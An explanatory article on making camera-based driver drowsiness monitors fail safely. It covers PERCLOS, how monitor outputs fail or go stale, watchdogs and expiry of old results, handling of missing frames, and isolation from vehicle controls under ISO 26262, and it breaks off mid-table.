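# Fail-safe design of learned perception systems that only warn

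## What is a warning-only perception system, and what does it mean for it to fail safely?

A warning-only perception system uses a trained model to estimate the state of a person or scene from sensor data, and warns a human based on that estimate. It does not control steering, braking or acceleration. The main example in road vehicles is the driver monitor, which usually uses a camera pointed at the driver's face to estimate whether the driver is drowsy, distracted or unresponsive.

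Suppose a driver monitor freezes on a motorway. It stops producing new estimates, and the symbol on the dashboard stays as it was. The steering and brakes still work, and the driver, who may or may not be getting sleepy, still has full control of the car. This kind of failure is often safe, but that depends on what else in the car uses the monitor's output and on whether the driver can tell that the monitor has stopped.

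Carmakers fit these monitors because tired drivers crash, though nobody knows exactly how often. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025) reports that police in Great Britain recorded fatigue as a contributory factor in 3.3% of fatal collisions, while estimates for all collisions in Europe run from 10 to 25%. The police figure is almost certainly too low, since it is hard to prove after a crash that a driver was drowsy. Since July 2024, every new car, van, lorry and bus in the European Union has had to carry a driver drowsiness and attention warning (DDAW). Manufacturers may infer drowsiness from steering patterns alone, but many now use a camera.

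### From camera to alert

*Low-Latency Embedded Driver Monitoring System with a Multi-Task Neural Network* (Scribano, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-based driver monitor. A small neural network finds the face in a frame shrunk to 320 × 240 pixels, and a tracking algorithm follows that face through later frames so that the detector need not run on every one. A second network takes the cropped face and returns 209 numbers in a single pass. Most of them are the coordinates of 98 points on the face. The rest describe the mouth, the angle of the head, how far each eyelid is open, whether each eye is visible, and whether the driver is smoking or using a phone. The middle-sized version of this second network takes about 14 milliseconds per image on a cheap embedded board.

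None of those numbers is a measure of drowsiness. A blink closes the eyes completely and means nothing, so the next stage has to add up evidence over time. The usual quantity is PERCLOS, the percentage of time for which the eyes are mostly closed:

$$\text{PERCLOS} = \frac{\text{time with the eyes at least 80\% closed}}{\text{total monitoring time}} \times 100\%$$

The PERCLOS measure comes from a driving-simulator study that Wierwille and colleagues published in 1994. *PERCLOS*, a US Federal Highway Administration technical brief from October 1998, reports the experiment that established its reputation. Fourteen men stayed awake for 42 hours and, every two hours, spent 20 minutes pressing a button whenever a light appeared. Of the six technologies tested, PERCLOS tracked missed responses best, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.97 for individual men. Those figures cover only ten of the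 men, because glare from other equipment spoiled the video of the other four. All six technologies did worse over single minutes than over whole 20-minute sessions, which matters for a device that must warn someone promptly.

The last stages turn PERCLOS into an alert. Scribano and colleagues' software compares it with two thresholds and assigns a danger level of 0, 1 or 2. It does the same for yawning, head position, phone use and smoking, and the worst of these levels sets the overall state to Safe, Low Awareness or Danger. Before that, the software starts in a fourth state, Calibration, while it measures the driver's normal eye opening. The EU rule requires a drowsiness warning at level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale, where a person is sleepy and needs some effort to stay awake.

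None of the four states stands for missing data, which can affect the result well before the alert. In an invented example, a one-minute window at ten frames a second contains 600 frames. The eyes are hidden by sunglasses or a turned head in 200 of them and visibly closed in 60 of the other 400. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) found that some studies count an eye as closed whenever the software cannot detect the pupil. That rule gives a PERCLOS of 43%. Counting hidden eyes as open gives 10%, and leaving those frames out gives 15%. The same driver can therefore be classed as in serious danger or perfectly fine, depending on how the software treats frames that contain no information on the eyes. The visibility output in the network of Scribano and colleagues at least allows a later stage to distinguish a closed eye from a hidden one.

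### Advisory, gating and actuating roles

The possible effects of a monitor failure depend on who or what uses the monitor's output. The cases can be sorted by how the vehicle's behavior changes if that output stops.

A perception system's output has an advisory role if it only ever informs or warns a human, who alone decides and acts. The DS 7 Crossback, a French car on sale since 2018, has a monitor of this kind. An infrared camera above the steering column tracks the driver's eyes, eyelids and neck, and a second camera follows the lane markings. If the system detects signs of drowsiness or distraction, it gives a sound and a visual alert.

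Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, by contrast, drives the car under limited conditions while the person behind the wheel reads email, and that person must be able to take over when asked. According to the owner's manual, as Deans and colleagues summarise it, the driver cannot engage Drive Pilot or keep using it if the monitoring camera cannot capture the driver's eyes. The monitoring system's output has a gating role here. It permits, limits or withdraws an action that another system carries out, so a camera fault changes what the car will do.

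An output has an actuating role when it commands or directly triggers a physical action, such as steering or braking. Deans and colleagues describe cars with emergency braking and lane keeping that may be able to stop safely in their lane when the monitor detects an unresponsive driver, for instance after a heart attack. Train vigilance devices, which brake if the driver does not respond, also have an actuating role. Whether such a system fails safely depends on more than what happens at the moment of failure. If the car's monitor stalls while the driver is well, the failure has no effect unless the driver later collapses, in which case the car does not stop.

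The same driver monitor can be both advisory and gating. Under its 2026 rules, Euro NCAP, the European programme that publishes safety ratings for new cars, gives its highest ratings only to cars that link information on the driver's state to the sensitivity of their assistance systems. Its test protocol, *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2026), includes a chapter on vehicle response in the part on driver monitoring. A single drowsiness estimate might therefore trigger a chime, which is an advisory use, and also make emergency braking start earlier, which is a gating use. If the estimate adjusted a collision warning instead of the braking, both uses would be advisory, because a human would still do all the braking. Since the role depends on how the output is used, an engineer has to assess separately whether each use fails safely. If the drowsiness estimate is stuck at "alert", a sleepy driver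 gets no chime, and any emergency braking that depends on the estimate also stays at the setting for someone who is awake.

### How an output fails

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between fault, error and failure, which everyday English treats as near-synonyms. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

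Suppose a programming mistake makes the face tracker lock onto the headrest when the driver leans forward. The mistake is a fault, which stays dormant until a driver leans forward. The tracker then stores the wrong face position, which is an error. If the driver nods off and no chime sounds, the system has failed. Many errors never cause a failure. If the camera drops one frame out of 600, for example, PERCLOS changes by less than 0.2 percentage points and the alert is the same. Other errors spread from one stage to the next. A camera that stops sending frames has failed, and that failure is an external fault for the face detector.

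In this vocabulary, service is correct only if it does what the system is for, so a system can meet its written specification and still fail. In a closed-track test described in Abe's review, 29 hours without sleep raised PERCLOS in 16 drivers aged 21 to 33 but left it unchanged in 17 drivers aged 50 to 65. A monitor could compute PERCLOS correctly and still fail drivers like the older group, in which case the fault would lie in the specification.

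Avižienis and colleagues sort failures first by whether the content or the timing of the output is wrong. For a drowsiness monitor the practical cases look like this:

| The output is | Example | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The program crashes and no estimate leaves it | Halt, with no output at all |
| Late | The chime for a closed-eye episode sounds after the car has left its lane | Timing |
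| Stale | The camera freezes and the last estimate, "Safe", stays in force | Halt, with the output stuck |
| Falsely present | A chime sounds for a wide-awake driver in dark glasses | Content |
| Wrong in value | PERCLOS reads 8% when the eyes were closed for 20% of the time | Content |

The output can also be erratic, flickering between Safe and Danger. Scribano and colleagues guard against this by letting the state fall to a lower danger level only after a cooling period. This deliberately errs on the side of caution, since an alert stays on briefly after its cause has gone.

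A missing or stale output is harder to notice in a warning system than in most machines, because a working system is also silent when there is nothing to warn about. A good drowsiness monitor is quiet for nearly all of most journeys, so a driver can't tell from its silence whether it has crashed.

It therefore matters whether anything signals the failure. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, in which a mechanism detects the loss and warns the user, from unsignalled ones. An unsignalled loss of function is commonly called a "silent failure", which is the sense that matters to a driver, but Avižienis and colleagues reserve "silent" for a system that delivers no output at all. The detecting mechanism might be a watchdog, an independent timer that reacts when a program fails to report on schedule. It can also go wrong, either by reporting a loss that hasn't happened or by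 missing a real one. A car can therefore give two kinds of false alarm: a drowsiness warning to an alert driver, and a failure notice about a working monitor.

Whole systems are named for the ways they fail. A fail-silent system fails, to an acceptable extent, only by producing no output, whereas a fail-passive system fails with its output stuck. A fail-operational system keeps performing its function after a fault, perhaps in reduced form. Steering with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels must be fail-operational, because it cannot safely stop working at speed.

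A fail-safe system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm they cause is about as large as the benefit of correct service. A lost drowsiness warning seems to qualify as minor only if the driver behaves as he would have with no monitor in the car, because then he loses just the benefit of the warning. A driver who relies on the monitor, treating the absence of a warning as evidence that all is well, can come to greater harm, so a fail-silent monitor is not automatically fail-safe.

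### What makes a default safe

A safe default is the state a system enters when it lacks valid information. That state must be acceptable without the information, the system must be able to reach it without the failed part, and whoever must then act has to know that the system has entered it.

Railway signalling is the classic example of fail-safe design. Engineers pass a small current through the rails of a section of track to hold a relay in position. A train's wheels divert the current, which releases the relay and sets the signal to stop. A broken wire or a flat battery also cuts the current and stops the trains, which is acceptable even when nobody can tell whether the line is clear. The relay's release does not depend on the broken part, and the driver of the next train sees a red light.

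Computer security took up the same idea. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information in computers, on a page reproduced in Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017). One of them, "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is that a system should refuse access unless it finds explicit permission. They reasoned that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to keep out someone who should get in, which people soon notice, whereas a faulty mechanism that denies access only in specified cases tends to let in someone who shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

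On this reasoning, a drowsiness monitor has the wrong default. It treats the driver as alert unless it finds evidence of sleepiness, so when it breaks, it treats every driver as alert, without warning. Reversing the default would mean that the car refuses to move until the monitor confirms that the driver is awake. That would give the monitor a gating role, which has its own hazards.

Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that denying access was a safe default only because Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind systems that give people information. Someone who fails to get a file is no worse off than before. Once software controls physical things, denying a human control may be the dangerous outcome. One of his examples is the Ethiopian Airlines 737 Max that crashed in March 2019, where software misled by faulty sensors put the aircraft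 into a dive against the pilots' efforts. Another is a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland, which lost its internet connection in an attack. The heaters kept rebooting to retry the connection until the heating shut off. The recovery routine depended on the connection that had failed, and it left the flats without heating, which was unacceptable in a Finnish winter. Residents had a freezing week before someone reconnected the system by hand.

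The frozen monitor on the motorway comes closer to failing safely than the heaters do. People drive without drowsiness warnings in any car that has no monitor, and society accepts that risk. The car reaches that state without any action by the monitor, provided that the stalled program cannot disturb the steering or the brakes. The remaining condition, that the driver should know the monitor has failed, is not met automatically. One aftermarket device that Deans and colleagues reviewed, the RVS-350, has a status light to show that the camera has found the driver's eyes. Such a light can easily meet the condition, as long as it depends on fresh detections and does not stay lit when the software hangs.

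A monitor with no connection to the brakes can still cause harm through its effect on what the driver does. The harm from a lost or late warning depends on how much the warning would have helped. In a study reported by the Federal Highway Administration, four of the fourteen men came back six months later for another 42 hours awake, this time with recorded messages and vibrations to rouse them. The alerts did not markedly reduce lapses beyond the minute in which they came. The study tested only four men in a laboratory, and it roused them on a schedule rather than when they lapsed, so it cannot establish how well warnings work on motorways. If the result carries over, though, a warning gives a drowsy driver a short time to get off the road, and one that arrives a few minutes late may have lost most of its value.

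False warnings also do harm. Deans and colleagues point out that they may make drivers lose confidence in the system and deactivate it. A driver who has switched the warnings off is in much the same position as one whose monitor has crashed, although he knows that he won't be warned.

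## What happens inside the monitor when inference stalls or times out?

A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers an image every 33.3 milliseconds, so a monitor that analyses every image must average no more than that per image. If it falls behind, images pile up, the program skips some of them, or the dashboard keeps showing an old result as if it were current. Which of these happens depends mostly on the ordinary software around the model, and changing a few lines of that code can change the outcome.

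### A time budget for one frame

Ahsani and Khalaj (2025), in *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware*, timed each stage of a driver monitor on two cheap computers. Their model classifies each image as one of 17 behaviours, such as texting, yawning or sleeping. The Raspberry Pi 5 runs it on a general-purpose processor, while the Google Coral board has a chip for neural networks. The table gives all times in milliseconds, and its last column is an invented time budget for a program that has to keep up with 30 frames a second.

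| Stage | Raspberry Pi 5 | Coral | Invented budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture and decode the image | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Resize and normalise it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Run the model | 38 | 22 | 13 |
| Interpret the output | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Update the display and send events | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 57 | 40 | 31 |

On the Pi, everything except the model takes 19 ms. If the stages run one after another, that leaves about 14 ms for a model that takes 38 ms. Preparing the next image while the model processes the current one would let the system handle about 26 frames a second, the most the model allows, but each answer would still arrive 57 ms after its image. In the car, Ahsani and Khalaj measured about 16 frames a second on the Pi and 25 on the Coral.

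Missing the target of 30 frames a second may not matter. A blink lasts a few tenths of a second, so 16 images a second will usually catch it, and Ahsani and Khalaj's software sounds no alert until a behaviour has lasted about a second. But the software measures that second in frames. Twenty frames last one second at 20 frames a second but 1.7 seconds at 12, so on a slow computer a behaviour must last longer before the alert sounds. Khan, Sharma and Arulalan (2026), in *Development of Low-Cost Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System using Eye Centre Tracking*, average eye measurements over the last 300 frames, which is 10 seconds at 30 frames a second and nearly 19 seconds at 16. Defining these rules in seconds keeps their durations the same when the frame rate drops.

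### Average and worst case

Published latencies are mostly averages or single figures. Scribano and colleagues report 24 ms when the face detector runs on every frame and 16 ms when it runs on every eighth. Neither figure includes the 50 ms they attribute to the camera, so a new result describes the driver as he was about 70 ms earlier. Even in the 16 ms configuration, one frame in eight still needs the detector and presumably takes about 24 ms. When they timed the models separately, they fixed the processor clocks at their maximum, which makes a benchmark repeatable but removes one cause of slowdowns on a real device.

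Some papers report the time to an alarm instead. Khan and colleagues report an average lag of 0.88 seconds over more than 1,200 trials for a system that runs on a Raspberry Pi 3 and uses no machine learning. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (Sawant, Kamble and colleagues, 2025) reports an alert in less than a second, using a webcam and a mid-range computer. Such times probably include a deliberate wait for several closed-eye frames in a row, and they don't show how regularly the software produces results.

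Percentiles are a more useful measure of delay. *TriDrive* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that combines a driver camera with road video and vehicle signals. It warns the driver but does not control the vehicle. It computes a warning score five times a second. In the last of three instrumented drives, half of the scores appeared within 135 ms of the driver image, 95% within 177 ms and 99% within 280 ms. That drive lasted 2,453 seconds, enough for about 12,300 scores, so roughly 120 took longer than 280 ms, and the 99th percentile does not limit how much longer they could take.

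A system can miss deadlines even when its average processing time is well within the limit. *faster-enhancer.c* (2026) reports a 30-minute test of speech-cleaning software on a phone. The median frame used 72% of the time allowed, yet 1.77% of frames finished late, about twice the rate in a short test. If a driver monitor missed the same share, it would lose 32 of its 1,800 frames each minute. These losses are harmless if they are spread evenly, but if they are consecutive, the monitor stalls for about a second. Test reports should therefore give the longest gap between results as well as the percentiles.

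Desk benchmarks of single components also give only lower bounds on running times in the car. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a traffic-sign recogniser that made 10,371 decisions in a moving vehicle, where each component ran more slowly than it had in isolation. The likely causes include camera capture and other programs running at the same time.

### Why a stage overruns

Several models often share one accelerator, and many accelerators can't interrupt a job once it has started. On Wang and colleagues' shared graphics processor, the model that tracks the driver's pose leaves gaps of about 46 ms between calls. A call to the road-video model takes about 70 ms and a call to the detector 96 ms, so neither fits in a gap, and the next pose image has to wait. On the second drive, a much heavier road-risk program also ran, solely to record data. It finished two video clips in 24 minutes, and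 meanwhile the ordinary road model ran at less than half its intended rate of twice a second. After Wang and colleagues switched off the heavy program, the rate recovered to 1.89 a second. Sharing a processor with vehicle control is a different and more serious hazard, which belongs with the question of how to keep the monitor away from the steering and brakes.

Heat takes longer to slow inference. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) reports tests of a vision-language model, which produces text about images, on a Raspberry Pi. After 14 to 17 minutes, the processor reached about 85 °C and lowered its clock speed, and the output rate fell by about 24%. A slowdown of that size would increase Ahsani and Khalaj's 57 ms to 75 ms. A short demonstration would have missed this slowdown. An attached neural-network chip doing the same work stayed below 56 °C and didn't slow.

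Software can reduce the load before throttling begins, for example by switching to a smaller model. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) tested this in simulation. Choosing between models by latency alone led to throttling in every hot run, while reading the temperature prevented it. When the deadline had 25% slack, however, choosing by latency gave more accurate results on time, because the smaller models could absorb the slowdown. Reading the temperature and throttling flags takes little time. In *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS* (2026), logging them twice a second on a Raspberry Pi added 1.33 ms per frame. Some in-car computers don't overheat, as in the traffic-sign trial, where the air conditioning kept the device cool.

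A queue can turn a small shortfall in processing speed into a large delay. Suppose that 30 images arrive each second, the program processes 16, and the rest wait in line. After one minute the program has processed 960 images, the newest of which was taken 32 seconds into the drive. The display is then 28 seconds out of date, even though the program never stopped. The backlog also fills the memory. An uncompressed colour image of 640 × 480 pixels takes 0.9 megabytes, so the 840 waiting images take nearly 800 megabytes. When memory runs out, the operating system may move data to slow storage, which causes long pauses, or kill the program.

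Some delays depend on the image. *Real-Time Sleepiness Detection for Driver State Monitoring System* (Ghimire, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tracks the eyes from frame to frame and restarts from face detection whenever it loses them. The program therefore does the most computation when the driver turns away or the light changes. Ahsani and Khalaj mention another source of jitter, which occurs when the Coral's special chip can't perform some step of a model and the ordinary processor has to do it. They checked that their final model ran entirely on the chip.

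The camera can also stop delivering images because of a loose connector or a crashed driver program. Software that waits for the next image without a time limit will then wait for the rest of the journey.

### How an old answer stays on the dashboard

This naive program has that fault:

```
state = "driver alert"

task 1, forever:
    image = camera.next_image()          # may never return
    state = interpret(model(image))

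task 2, every 100 ms:
    dashboard.show(state)
```

If the camera or the model hangs, task 1 stops, but task 2 keeps showing whatever the variable contains. That is usually "driver alert", since most drivers are awake most of the time. The program also shows "driver alert" before it has processed any images.

The solution is to make results expire. As each image arrives, the software attaches a frame number and capture time, which stay with the result through every later stage. The time has to come from a clock that only runs forward, since a correction to the car's clock could otherwise make an old result look new. Any component that uses the result subtracts the capture time from the current time and treats the result as missing if the difference exceeds a maximum age. The age must be measured from when the image was captured. If it were measured from when the model finished, the results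 in the queue example would look fresh while describing the driver 28 seconds earlier.

A maximum age that is too short will reject good results. Just before a new result arrives, the previous one is as old as the processing time plus the interval between results. The limit $A_{\max}$ therefore has to satisfy

$$A_{\max} \geq L + T$$

where $L$ is the longest processing time in normal operation and $T$ is the interval between results. For Ahsani and Khalaj's Pi, taking 57 ms as $L$, this comes to about 120 ms, so a limit of 200 ms would tolerate one skipped frame. For the prototype of Wang and colleagues, 280 ms of processing and a 200 ms interval give 480 ms. Under a limit of 200 ms, a typical score would appear at an age of 135 ms and expire 65 ms later, which would leave the monitor without a valid score about two-thirds of the time.

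Wang and colleagues limit how old inputs can be. If required inputs are stale, their prototype leaves the warnings to the driver monitor in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. That monitor runs on a different processor from the models that feed the prototype, so a stall on the graphics processor need not stop both. The score for risk on the road ahead stays valid for ten seconds. Its median age in normal running was 0.4 seconds, so the limit seldom matters, but it is generous. A car at 110 km/h covers 306 metres in ten seconds, and the road ahead may look quite different by then.

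Frame numbers add information that ages don't. A jump from 812 to 815 means two frames are missing, and an unchanged number means the result is a repeat. To prevent a backlog, the program can keep only one image waiting and overwrite it whenever a new one arrives. It then always works on the newest image and records how many it has skipped. In Wang and colleagues' final drive, new images overwrote 3.9% of the inputs to the pose model, which did much less harm than analysing every frame late would have done.

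In many cars, the program that sounds the chime runs on a different computer from the model and receives the model's results over the vehicle's network. Engineers protect these messages with a method called end-to-end protection, in which the sender adds a counter, a checksum and an identifier for the message type. The receiver rejects a message whose checksum doesn't match its contents, detects lost or repeated messages from the counter, and raises a fault if nothing arrives in time. These checks catch transmission errors, but they don't show that the contents are new. Long after the model has crashed, a communication task can still pack its last "driver alert" result into a new message every 100 ms, with a rising counter and a correct checksum. The message therefore also needs the frame number and capture time of the original image.

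A prediction can arrive on time and still be wrong, and a timing check cannot catch that. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) describes a monitor that can reject its own unreliable predictions.

### Heartbeats, watchdogs and restarts

Expiry prevents an old result from being treated as new, but it doesn't get the monitor running again. That requires a mechanism that detects the stall and acts on it.

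A watchdog can check for a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) applies this method to a self-driving car, where one layer of the system monitors another layer's heartbeats to detect when it has stopped sending them. The paper also lists message-rate monitoring as a technique. The watchdog should not depend on the computer it supervises. According to the documentation for CentOS, a Linux operating system, an external watchdog can respond even when the system is unresponsive.

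A useful heartbeat comes from the end of the pipeline, and only after the pipeline outputs a result with a higher frame number than the last one. A heartbeat from a separate timer task shows only that the timer task works, and it can continue for hours while the model hangs.

AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, publishes standards for vehicle software. Its *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2023) distinguishes alive, deadline and logical supervision. All three rely on checkpoints, which are marked places in a program that report when execution reaches them. For a driver monitor, alive supervision would check that the pipeline publishes about the expected number of results each second. Deadline supervision would check the time between two checkpoints, such as "image received" and "result published". A program that compares these times only at the second checkpoint cannot detect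 that execution never reached it, so it needs alive supervision too. Logical supervision checks the order of the checkpoints and would catch a program that went from "image received" straight to "result published" without running the model.

When the watchdog timer expires, it usually restarts the program or the whole computer. This often works, but it can take longer than the stall. In the three drives of Wang and colleagues, the prototype took between 51 and 84 seconds to become ready. On the last drive it was ready 97.9% of the time, and the 51-second start-up accounted for nearly all of the rest. Restarting one program may be quicker than starting the whole device, but restarting too soon could still turn a two-second gap into a one-minute gap. The watchdog should therefore wait much longer than the maximum age of a result. It also needs a longer timeout during start-up, or it will keep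 restarting the monitor before the monitor is ready.

A restart can also make later results unreliable. The calibration in Scribano and colleagues' software assumes that the driver is alert. If a restart after three hours of driving repeats the calibration on a drowsy driver, drooping eyelids become the baseline. The program should store the earlier calibration and reload it if the same person is still driving.

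If the fault is permanent, restarting won't fix it, and the monitor can keep restarting indefinitely. A restart limit prevents this. For example, after three restarts in ten minutes, the monitor stays off for the rest of the journey and the driver gets a failure notice. The program has to store the restart count outside its working memory so that the count isn't lost when it restarts.

### A state machine for missing results

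A small state machine combines these safeguards. The thresholds below are invented and suit a monitor about as fast as Ahsani and Khalaj's. The monitor starts in the unavailable state because it has no results yet.

| State | When | Alerts | What the driver sees | Never sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The newest result is at most 0.2 s old | All active | The usual symbol | A result without its capture time |
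| Suspect | The newest result is 0.2 to 1 s old | A current chime may finish, but no new one starts | No change | "Driver alert" |
| Unavailable | The newest result is over 1 s old, or the monitor has reached its restart limit | All stop | A failure notice after 3 s | Any estimate of the driver's state |
| Recovering | Results have returned, but have not yet been on time for 1 s | Fresh signs of danger can start an alert | Any failure notice stays on | "Driver alert" |

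In pseudocode:

```
task 1, forever:
    image  = slot.take_newest()                # queue with one place
    answer = interpret(model(image.pixels))
    publish(answer, image.number, image.captured_at)

task 2, every 50 ms, in a separate process:
    r   = newest_published()
    age = clock.now() - r.captured_at          # infinite if no result exists

    if r.number > last_number:
        last_number = r.number
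        watchdog.reset_timer()                 # expires after 3 s

    if restart_limit_reached or age > 1.0 s:
        state = UNAVAILABLE
    else if state is UNAVAILABLE or RECOVERING:
        state = NORMAL if on_time_for(1.0 s) else RECOVERING
    else:
        state = SUSPECT if age > 0.2 s else NORMAL

    if state is NORMAL:
        send(r)
    else if state is RECOVERING and age <= 0.2 s and r.answer is DANGER:
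        send(r)
    else:
        send(NO_VALID_ESTIMATE, state)
```

The watchdog's timer resets only if task 1 has produced new output and task 2 has run, so a hang in either task leads to a restart. The program that sounds the chime applies its own time limit to messages from task 2. If task 2 dies and the messages stop, that program switches to "unavailable" by itself.

During recovery, the monitor deliberately requires less evidence to warn the driver than to report "driver alert". One fresh image series showing closed eyes is reason to warn at once, but "driver alert" describes a longer period, part of which the monitor has just missed. The suspect state exists because short delays are common, and without it every skipped frame or two would count as a failure.

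The failure notice appears only after three seconds, although other programs are notified immediately that no valid estimate exists. A driver can't do anything useful with a notice that appears and vanishes within a second, and people soon learn to ignore a symbol that flickers on every journey. The delay means that the driver doesn't know about the shortest gaps. How quickly the law requires a notice, and for which faults, is a separate matter.

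### Two seconds without results

Suppose the graphics processor jams for two seconds while the car is travelling at 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres a second. The monitor becomes suspect after 0.2 seconds and 6 metres, and unavailable after one second and 31 metres. Results return after two seconds, when the car has covered 61 metres, and the monitor is back to normal a second later. The watchdog does not expire, and the driver sees nothing.

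The software has lost 60 of the 1,800 frames in its 60-second PERCLOS window and needs a rule for handling them. Suppose the eyes are closed in 252 of the other 1,740 frames, and the monitor warns at a PERCLOS of 15%.

If the software resets the window, it discards 58 seconds of good data because of two bad seconds. It then needs a full minute to refill the window, during which the car travels 1.8 kilometres. If it instead calculates PERCLOS from the few frames it has, a single 0.3-second blink in the first second gives a value of 30%.

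Holding the last PERCLOS value is harmless for two seconds, but over two minutes it would be no better than the naive program. Filling the gap with copies of the last single-frame result is riskier. If the jam begins during a blink, the window gains 60 closed-eye frames and PERCLOS rises to 17.3%. The driver also appears to have shut his eyes for two seconds, which may set off a separate alarm. If the jam begins while his eyes are open, the copies lower PERCLOS to 14.0%, regardless of what his eyes did during the jam.

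The third method is to leave out the missing frames. The software calculates 252/1,740, or 14.5%, and records that this value is based on 96.7% of the window. It can also calculate the range of possible true values, from 14.0% if the eyes were open throughout the gap to 17.3% if they were closed throughout. With 270 closed frames instead of 252, the lowest possible value would be 15%, so the warning would be justified no matter what happened during the gap.

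Discounting missing frames assumes that the driver's eyes behaved in the gap much as they did in the rest of the minute. That is reasonable when a jammed processor caused the gap, since the jam is unrelated to his eyelids, but less reasonable when he caused it by turning his head or slumping forward. The software should therefore record why each frame is missing.

After a ten-second stall, 300 frames are missing, and the lowest and highest possible PERCLOS values are almost 17 percentage points apart. If the software requires valid frames for 90% of the window, it can't use PERCLOS again until 54 seconds after results return, because the gap only begins to leave the window after 50 seconds. This is hardly better than a reset. Accepting 80% would make PERCLOS available at once but less certain, and the lowest possible value could still justify a warning in the meantime.

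Two seconds make up a much larger part of the evidence for distraction. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set the EU's requirements for the advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW). At 50 km/h or more, a car must normally warn the driver once he has looked down, for instance at his lap, for 3.5 seconds. Suppose the jam begins when he has been looking down for 2.5 seconds, and he keeps looking down throughout.

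| What the software does | Warning comes after | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| No jam occurs | 3.5 s | 107 m |
| Counts the gap as looking down | 4.5 s | 138 m |
| Pauses the timer during the gap | 5.5 s | 168 m |
| Resets the timer | 8.0 s | 244 m |

Resetting the gaze timer more than doubles the delay, and a fault that came back every three seconds would prevent the warning altogether. The annex forbids resetting the timer because of a "possible image processing artefact" or because the driver's gaze briefly leaves the area. The manufacturer decides how long an interruption the timer must tolerate, with a minimum of 50 milliseconds, or one and a half frames at 30 frames a second. The rule sets no maximum and doesn't specify whether a two-second jam counts as an artefact. A manufacturer could therefore probably reset the timer after such a jam and still comply, though the table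 suggests this would be a poor choice.

Counting the gap as time spent looking down gives the earliest warning, but it produces a false alarm if the driver looked up during the gap. A reasonable compromise is to count short gaps if the driver is looking down both before and after, and to pause the timer during longer ones.

### What published prototypes report

| Prototype | Speed reported | Treatment of late or missing results |
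|---|---|---|
| Ahsani and Khalaj | 57 and 40 ms per frame | None reported |
| Scribano and colleagues | 16 to 24 ms, without the camera | None reported |
| Sawant and colleagues | Alert in under 1 s | None reported |
| Khan and colleagues | Average lag of 0.88 s | None reported |
| Ghimire and colleagues | "Real time", without latency figures | Restarts face detection when it loses the eyes; nothing for late results |
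| Wang and colleagues | 135, 177 and 280 ms (50th, 95th and 99th percentiles) | Falls back on another monitor when inputs are stale |

The papers on five of these six prototypes mention no timeout, watchdog or expiry of old results. The code may still contain such safeguards, and researchers presenting a faster model have little reason to describe them. Scribano and colleagues mention real-time guarantees on a busy processor as future work. The accuracy and average speed reported in such papers don't show how the monitors behave when they stall.

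According to *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, a page in Tesla's owner's manual, the touchscreen shows a visual warning whenever the drowsiness warning is unavailable.

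## How is the monitor kept from affecting steering, brakes and throttle?

A driver monitor that a carmaker calls warning-only may still be able to affect steering, brakes or throttle, depending on the car's wiring, processors and power supply. Its software may share a network with the brakes or a processor with the steering assistance. If that software stalls, crashes or runs out of control, it may delay or corrupt a function that controls the car's motion. The carmaker therefore has to demonstrate that this can't happen.

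The prototype built by Scribano and colleagues outputs only an alert level. Its camera, neural-network and decision programs exchange messages through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework for robot software. Unless someone configures extra security, ROS lets any program on its network publish any kind of message. If an engineer connected steering software to the same network, the monitor could send it commands, although nothing in the monitor's code does so.

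### What the safety standard requires

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road-vehicle electronics, the carmaker has to show "freedom from interference". TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) explains that one element is free from interference from another if no failure of the other can cause it to fail. A failure that spreads from one element to another is called a cascading failure. The requirement applies in one direction, so a fault in the monitor must not make the steering software fail, though a fault in the steering software may make the monitor fail.

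The standard distinguishes three kinds of interference, and AUTOSAR (2024), in *Overview of Functional Safety Measures in AUTOSAR*, lists its example faults for each:

- Timing and execution: one program blocks another, or uses processor time meant for it. A monitor stuck in an endless loop might do this to the steering software.
- Memory: one program overwrites another's data, or a program reads data while they are changing. A face tracker with a bad array index might overwrite a stored steering angle.
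- Exchange of information: messages get lost, delayed, repeated or corrupted, a receiver accepts a message from the wrong sender, or a sender blocks the channel for everyone else.

The amount of evidence the carmaker needs depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. QM, for "quality management", is below A and means that ordinary development practice is enough. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure to the situation in which it matters (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means that drivers can hardly avoid the harm). Adding the three numbers gives the same level as the table in the standard: 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C, 10 is D, and anything lower is QM. The ratings below are invented.

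| Malfunction | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chime sounds for an alert driver | 1 | 4 | 1 | QM |
| No warning reaches a drowsy driver | 3 | 2 | 3 | B, or QM |
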